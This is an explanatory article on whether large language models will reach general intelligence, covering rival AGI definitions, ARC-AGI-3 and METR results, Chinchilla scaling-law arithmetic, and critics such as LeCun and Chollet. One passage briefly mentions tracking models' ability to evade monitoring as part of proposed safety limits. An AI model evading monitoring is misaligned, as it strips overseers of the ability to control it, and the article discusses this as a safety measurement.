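# Will large language models reach artificial general intelligence? Company claims and independent evidence

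## What does it mean to say a language model is, or will become, generally intelligent?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human breadth of ability, but researchers have not agreed on a definition or a test. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). For years afterwards, mainly a small research community used the term. With the rise of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, it has become a commercial claim. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA,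 said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, a research association, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a threshold.

### From text prediction to an agent

An LLM is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn input text into a prediction. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split an enormous body of text into short pieces called tokens, feed the network a passage, and have it assign a probability to every possible next token. If the token that comes next in the text had probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas behind much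 of the optimism about bigger models, relate model size, data and computing power to this prediction error and include no term for intelligence.

After pretraining, a network only continues text. Developers train it further to follow instructions, and much of this work is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, this has produced reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI says Astra resulted from work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers and users intend). A model trained this way still produces one token at a time, but "it just predicts the next word" is an incomplete description because its training no longer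 consists only of imitating text.

A model on its own does nothing between requests. An agent is a model plus a harness, the software that sends it observations, carries out the actions it chooses, feeds back the results and decides what stays in its memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the harness matters. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, tested every model in the same plain harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping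 them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model's weights.

OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize found the same pattern in its own tests of Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, at its maximum reasoning setting, scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in one that preserves its reasoning between requests. The best run, at a lower setting, reached 99.9%.

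A benchmark score applies to a model run in a particular harness at particular settings, and its meaning depends on the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 scores are based on how the number of moves compares with a human baseline, so 38.3% is not the share of games won. OpenAI put the average human tester at about 48% on the same scale, although people can solve all of the games.

General intelligence can be attributed to the model alone or to the whole system. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would test the system, because companies often do not disclose its parts and nobody uses the model without them. They concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

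### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who connects language models with AGI may mean that current models are already AGI. Much of the argument over this claim is about what "AGI" means, because two people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

A different claim is that scaling the present method, with larger networks, more data and more computing power, will be enough to reach general intelligence. This forecast is wrong if progress stalls before models meet the definition its defender has chosen.

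A more modest forecast is that systems built around language models will reach AGI with additions, such as a lasting memory or some way of learning after release. Critics who think that LLMs lack something essential can accept this forecast if they think engineers can supply it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) suggests that long-term memory could be a module that keeps adjusting a model's weights as it gains experience. If AGI needs such a module, the forecast about scaling would be wrong, but this one could still be right.

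The two forecasts are harder to tell apart than either side tends to admit. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning retained, whereas ARC Prize's standard harness discarded it, so it is hard to say whether retaining reasoning is part of the present method or an addition to it. The present method also keeps changing. A few years ago it was mostly pretraining, and now it includes a great deal of reinforcement learning. If defenders of scaling count every new technique as part of the method, their forecast can never be proved wrong, so it is meaningful only if it specifies the method and a date.

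### What the definitions measure

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Outsiders could in principle measure this, and it is the definition that matters most to anyone worried about their job. But economic value depends on more than ability. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a Google DeepMind team, note in *Position: Levels of AGI* that legal or social obstacles may keep a capable system from doing paid work, and that some abilities have no clear price. Hendrycks and colleagues object that economic value does not imply general intelligence either, since the iPhone earns billions without it. In a newer statement, *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), uses the term AGI without defining it.

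Morris and colleagues separate breadth from level of skill. In their scheme a system is either narrow or general, and its skill falls into one of five levels:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the median of adults who have the skill
- Expert: the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: the 99th
- Superhuman: better than everyone

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. In September 2023 the team rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" because they were competent at short essays and simple code but weaker at mathematics and facts. That rating is now out of date. Three years later, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI figures collected by the AGI Society.

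Morris and colleagues think that most older definitions of AGI correspond to their Competent level, and the one in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional. They don't specify which tasks belong on the list or what share of them a system must pass, so anyone rating a 2026 model has to make those choices first. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also object to having only two levels of breadth and propose five.

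Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of 33 that includes both the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the prominent LLM critic Gary Marcus, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. It has ten components worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%, and both score zero for storing new long-term memories. The group says the equal weights are a convention. The total can also be misleading, because a system that scored 90% but couldn't store memories would have a kind of amnesia.

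Hendrycks and colleagues also distrust workarounds that they regard as masking a model's weaknesses, such as using a huge context window (the text a model can take in at once) in place of memory, or a search engine in place of recall. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system accomplishes, not how, and would generally let it use its built-in tools, though they worry that a search engine would spoil a test of memory. The two groups could easily judge the same agent differently.

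ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and rejects accumulated skill as the measure. The idea comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, given the learner's prior knowledge and experience. Two students with the same mark are not equally bright if one needed a week of study and the other a year. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* argues that a developer with unlimited data can "buy" skill for a system that generalises poorly.

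The difficulty is deciding what to count as experience. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves in the game, and Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels when it ran in the harness that preserved its reasoning. The benchmark does not count Astra's pretraining text, which is far more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

| Definition | What it measures | Human yardstick | When a system qualifies |
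|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Humans, unspecified | It outperforms them at most such work |
| Morris and colleagues | Breadth and level of skill | Adults who have the skill | It reaches the median on most cognitive tasks (Competent AGI) |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | It scores 100% |
| ARC Prize | Efficiency in learning new skills | Human learners | It can acquire any human skill as efficiently |

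### The argument that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that the chatbots of that year were already generally intelligent. They treated generality as the defining property. The models could discuss almost any topic, carry out a wide range of tasks, work in several languages and pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, published by Scientific American in September 2026. He regards level of intelligence as a separate dimension, so he counts the first LLMs as general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator as narrow even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

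Agüera y Arcas also explains why a single training task should produce breadth. Predicting the next word of an arbitrary text takes both grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world the text describes. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider capacity. Human brains are a poor guide here because people who lose language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, whereas he says linguistic and reasoning abilities do not separate cleanly in LLMs.

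Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but argue that it is not enough. In their view, a model that can attempt any calculation but often gets it wrong is not yet general in a useful sense. This was a strong reply in 2023, but it weakens as models become more reliable, because Morris and colleagues did not dispute the models' breadth.

In the February 2026 *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, four academics from philosophy, linguistics and computer science argue that generally intelligent systems already exist "by reasonable standards" (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They assume that humans have general intelligence and judge machines by the kind of behavioural evidence that people accept for one another. They cite a Turing test, in which judges converse by text and decide who is human. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of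 the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Chen and colleagues also cite gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems that models helped to prove, and scientific hypotheses that later experiments confirmed. They think sceptics who always predict failure just beyond the latest success are defending a dogma rather than a theory.

The Turing test is the weakest evidence on that list, since its history shows how easily people can be fooled. The mathematical evidence is much stronger and has grown stronger still. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks of points and lines.

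Musser also spoke to two veterans of the AGI research community who disagree with Agüera y Arcas. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, says that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power on simple queries. It would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. His objection is about learning efficiency, including the use of pretraining text, which ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. But his standard is above human level, so a system could fail it and still meet every definition in the table.

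Goertzel, whose book carried the term, uses Astra in his own work. He finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Saying that it can match his work concedes a lot, since most definitions require only human-level ability. His claim about creativity is harder to assess. Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate creativity and measure it objectively, and it is hard to show that a model lacks a creative spark when it settles open conjectures.

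### One system, two verdicts

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig classed GPT-4, among other models, as AGI. By the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, it was about a quarter of the way there. It scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 6 for reading and writing, but zero for on-the-spot reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing. More testing of GPT-4 would not resolve the disagreement, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider a broad range of tasks sufficient for AGI, while Hendrycks and colleagues rule out any model that is missing a faculty.

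Whether Astra counts as AGI also depends on the definition. It clearly has the breadth that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wanted. Whether it meets ARC Prize's definition remains open, because that definition covers any human skill, while the benchmark's games are small closed worlds with fixed rules and goals. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress and does not claim that Astra is AGI. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 all above 97% on the same benchmark. Even a perfect score cannot establish that a model is AGI, though a poor one would have counted heavily against the claim.

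Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, made this kind of comparison across whole families of definitions. The paper tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability score or the learning-efficiency view, and it could not be judged under economic definitions such as OpenAI's because there was not enough evidence that the systems were replacing human labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not hold for the models of late 2026.

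## Why would scaling language models lead to general intelligence?

The argument for scaling has three steps. First, a language model's prediction error falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Second, a model learns the easy patterns in text early, so reducing the error further takes more knowledge and better reasoning. Third, a system with enough of both will be skilled at nearly everything people write about, which is close to general intelligence. Researchers have measured the fall in error directly. The second step is an inference, and the third is based partly on test results and partly on extrapolation.

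### What a scaling law predicts

In 2020 a study led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, advised developers with ten times the computing power to make their models 5.5 times larger but to use only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that model size and data should grow equally. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

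L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's average prediction error per token at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the extra error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error due to limited training.
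- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. The exponents α and β set how fast each extra error shrinks.

The constants in the original paper were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research institute Epoch AI, recovered 240 data points from one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early. Their version implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the replication implies about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann's team actually used for their own large model, Chinchilla. The corrected formula is:

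L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If both numbers grow tenfold, the formula gives:

| | Chinchilla's size and data | Ten times each |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Irreducible error (E) | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Extra error from model size | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
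| Extra error from limited data | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 1.9739 | 1.8862 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much computation, about 6 × 10^25 operations instead of 6 × 10^23. This increase lowers the loss by 0.088, or about 4%. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and no model could get it above 16.2% on this text. Another hundredfold increase would lower the loss by only 0.039.

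The part of the error that training can remove has shrunk by more than half, so the four per cent improvement is larger than it sounds. Whether that matters depends on what the model learned in removing it, which the formula does not measure. Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.886 whether the model can write a working program or pass a law exam.

The prediction is also an extrapolation, because Chinchilla is larger than any model used to fit the formula, and the 700-billion-parameter model is far larger than Chinchilla. The tests in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) show that the formula's forecasts get worse as the gap in computing power widens between the models used in the fit and the model being predicted. The advice about balancing data and parameters is more reliable. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*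 (2025) shows that the best ratio of data to parameters stays nearly constant as long as α and β are nearly equal, which they are in the corrected formula.

### From lower error to wider skill

The second step is Agüera y Arcas's point that predicting text takes knowledge of the world. To continue "17 × 24 =" correctly, for example, a model needs either a memorised answer or a way to multiply.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that training a compressor on a very large body of data produces intelligence, and that AI's many other techniques mostly harness it. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a code can give short labels to likely tokens and long ones to unlikely tokens.

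The inference is plausible but loose. Loss is an average over tokens, and it can fall noticeably without much improvement in reasoning, because a model has memorised more boilerplate or become slightly better at punctuation. The average also gives every token the same weight, regardless of its importance. Suppose that one token in a thousand requires hard reasoning, and that a model's probability for those tokens jumps from 1% to 90%. Its loss would fall by only 0.0045, about a twentieth of the gain in the worked example. So an enormous improvement in reasoning could barely change the loss.

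Hoffmann's team compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model that was four times larger but had trained on far less text, using the same total computing power. The corrected formula puts Gopher's loss at 2.000 and Chinchilla's at 1.974, a tiny difference, yet Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. This supports the third step, since the improvement was broad and nobody had trained Chinchilla for those tasks in particular, but the researchers had to test the finished model to discover the improvement.

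Specific abilities have not become much easier to predict since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth foresaw which abilities would appear at which level of loss. But according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's own test data began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. He may be right, but no scaling law connects those losses to any ability.

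### Scaling after pretraining

Since about 2024, developers have scaled up reinforcement learning too, with more problems and more attempts at each. They have also increased the computation a model uses when it answers, mainly by letting it write out longer reasoning. Neither appears in Hoffmann's formula. The two methods work together because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long reasoning well. But unlike training, which a developer pays for once, answer-time computation costs money with every question.

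In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much computing power it takes to improve a model through reinforcement learning and through longer reasoning at answer time. He worked from OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, its reasoning models of 2024 and 2025. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. The chart for o3 fits this, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. With longer reasoning, going from 20% to 80% takes only about 100 times more answer-time computation.

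Ord argues that scaling up reinforcement learning looked cheap because it started from a very low base. If it accounts for 1% of the training budget, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Once it accounts for half, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. He concludes that such increases will soon be impractical, and that most further gains from this approach will have to come from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every use.

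One reply is that Ord measured particular methods on a particular exam. AI companies have a strong incentive to find more efficient methods, which could reach the same score with far less computing power. Exam percentages are also an imperfect measure of ability. The last few points may be worth more or less than the first fifty, so the large amount of computing power needed for each point does not settle whether the result is worthwhile.

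Progress since o1 gives Ord's critics some support. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by the blogger nostalgebraist, examines the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On this scale, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because it made the same shift to reinforcement learning later. Both companies then roughly held their new pace, with no sign yet of the slowdown one would expect from Ord's figures. This doesn't refute Ord, because companies may have kept up the pace by spending more on longer answers, as he predicted.

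Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### When loss and ability come apart

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured before any reinforcement learning. The losses, which he calls log-perplexity, are for a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase, so they can't be compared with those in the worked example. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI has since got it below 0.8.

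Most of that later fall is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the data as evidence that pretraining can still improve models.

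Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Tracking only the loss in those years would therefore have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

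The sudden drop in 2026 has several possible explanations. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up, and extrapolating from it would be a mistake. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a model's error per token depends on how the text is split.

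Whatever the cause, overall ability did not speed up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers found no corresponding break in the Epoch index or in METR's own capability index. They hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model that reasons more effectively over a long answer could improve on benchmarks while its loss stays nearly the same.

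Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. For this to work, loss has to track what makes a model powerful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve and a list of objections. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits.

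His main objection is that loss misses the effect of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, the capability index that Anthropic uses. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) also lists his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
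| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their ability scores differ by 15.5 points. Although GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, both reasoning models score higher on ability.

Kaplan also objects that a company can shift its loss by changing its training mix or the test format, and that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He would track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own interest in how any limit works, but the pattern in the table does not depend on its motives. Pachocki proposed using loss alongside other measurements, so his position does not require loss to capture everything.

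### METR's time horizons

METR measures the ability of AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Researchers time people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's chance of success is one half. Because task length is measured in human time, an agent with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes. It will fail at about half of such tasks.

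In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that models' time horizon, the length of tasks they can complete, was doubling about every 3.6 months as of November 2026, or growing tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

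*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, also estimated growth at about tenfold a year, and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, but the forecast covers 2027 as well.

The individual estimates are uncertain. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the task set had few very long tasks, that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them, and that the best models had nearly saturated the set. Harder tasks added since then partly address these problems.

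Whether the tasks are realistic is a bigger worry. METR's update included some tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are also improving on work that is hard to score, but from a lower level.

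In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the horizons that people extrapolate from benchmark scores, at a stricter 80% success rate, with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for their own research work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam criticizes the extrapolation, not METR's measurements, but the gap is a good reason not to read a horizon as the length of job that a model can take over from an employee.

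The time horizon is also limited as evidence for the scaling argument because METR plots it against date, not computing power. The trend is strong evidence of progress, but it combines the effects of larger training runs, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, better harnesses and better methods, so it is weak evidence about which of these caused the progress.

### Better algorithms or more computing power

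Kaplan says that most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan says public estimates have typically been too high.

That total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov adds in a reply that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The 700-billion-parameter model in the worked example would need about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is of the same order as the ceiling Kaplan gives. With the methods of 2022, that much compute would have given a 4% lower loss than Chinchilla's, but Anthropic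 used less than twice as much to train some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026.

This suggests that developers have done more than make the same models bigger. Computing power still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Many new methods help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. If a company adopts that design while scaling up, no one can cleanly separate the algorithm's contribution from that of the added computing power.

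Finding better methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With those exponents, doubling the computing power for experiments with the same staff would speed up progress by about 37%. The exponents are assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that progress depends on experiments.

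Whether scale alone is enough therefore depends on what is scaled. If scaling means a larger network and more text with the methods of 2022, recent progress is poor evidence that it is enough, because most of that progress came from other changes. Larger models might still have reached general intelligence eventually, but nobody has tested this. If scaling means putting more computing power into pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer answers and research on better methods, the trends are much more favourable, although "alone" no longer fits well. The case is then weakest for work that no program can check, where reinforcement learning is hard to apply and models still trail people on METR's judgment tasks. An ability that the present method doesn't produce at all, such as lasting memory, would be a separate obstacle. Developers could not detect it from falling loss, because they measure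 loss on fixed text with a model that has stopped learning.

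## What do critics say language models lack, and has it appeared since?

Different critics say language models lack a model of the physical world, the ability to learn from few examples, learning that continues after training, or reliable abstraction. Others say the field needs new research ideas as well as scale. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts only that scale is enough. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would build intelligence on a different foundation. François Chollet and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are in between, since both would combine neural networks with something closer to a computer program. If an addition gave a language model a missing ability, that would count against LeCun's view but fit Sutskever's well.

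### A model of the physical world

LeCun said in February 2025 that AI would not reach human level "by just scaling up LLMs", as Fortune (2025) reported. He thinks an intelligent agent needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how the agent's own actions would change it. With a good world model, an agent can test a plan before acting. He considers predicting raw words or pixels a poor way to build one because so much of the detail is irrelevant, such as the movement of each leaf in a video of a tree in the wind.

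His alternative is JEPA, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and makes its predictions in that form. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article on the alternatives to LLMs, describes an early result in which a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had not seen before.

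If LeCun is right, a language model should do badly when it has to work out how an unfamiliar environment responds to its actions. Experiments on small models have had mixed results. In 2022, researchers trained an early GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They found that the model had formed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. A more recent study found that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a sound world model. The models it tested learned to predict turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City almost perfectly, yet their internal map of the city was full of impossible routes.

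GPT-6 Astra's performance on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence against LeCun. ARC Prize designed the games partly to test whether a system could build a causal model of a new environment, and concluded that Astra could. Astra kept notes in its own algebra-like shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote software for each game. For a maze with moving guards, it modelled their patrols and checked its predictions against what happened.

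These results make it hard to argue that a language model cannot build a world model at all. But the games have fixed rules and no chance events, while LeCun's claim is about the physical world. Transformer points out that a teenager in Florida can get a driving licence after 50 supervised hours, while LLMs still cannot drive. Waymo's self-driving cars, which run on other kinds of AI, have covered more than 200 million miles. The comparison with a teenager is a little unfair, since the teenager has already spent about sixteen years seeing and moving around. But that experience is LeCun's point, because people don't learn physical skills such as catching a ball by reading about them.

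The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence takes a milder view in its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025). Its chapter on robots and other embodied systems argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge that everyone takes for granted, which an agent can get only by interacting with the world. The chapter also says that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect.

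Other companies' world models are also at an early stage. Google's Genie 3 generates interactive scenes that last a few minutes, in which an agent can do little besides walk and jump. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model start-up Odyssey, compares the current general-purpose systems to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. World models are an alternative to scaling, but they too will need far more data to improve as GPT-2's successors did. The ideal data is first-person video of everyday tasks, and start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

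### Learning from few examples

Chollet argues that the race to build larger models blurred the line between memorised skill and general intelligence, as The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports. He thinks an intelligent system should approach a new problem as a programmer does, by assembling a solution from reusable pieces. His lab, Ndea, is trying to build a system that adds new pieces to its library as it solves problems, according to The Decoder. If he is right, a model whose developers only scale up pretraining will fail at puzzles unlike those it trained on, however large it is.

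Chollet's prediction held up well for years. On ARC-AGI-1, his original set of puzzles, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on the public puzzles, but not on those in the test. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no GPT model had before, and that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. GPT-4.5, a very large model without o3's training in reasoning, still did far worse than people on ARC puzzles. Chollet was therefore right about pretraining alone, but his prediction did not hold for language models with further training. A year later, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still maintained that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

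He was more cautious about what the whole method could do. In February 2026 he wrote that the best models did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3 with a minimal harness, but that scores would "go up fast" if the big companies targeted it. He expected saturation in "about one year". Astra reached saturation in about seven months, using the harness that preserves its reasoning.

ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, also had to revise a prediction. It had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even on games they could solve, but Astra needed about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize acknowledged this in a post that Chollet reviewed before publication. Both revisions concern a benchmark, not the arrival of AGI. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated one of Chollet's harsher remarks, that OpenAI had set back AGI by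 five to ten years, but he said it in 2024, before o3.

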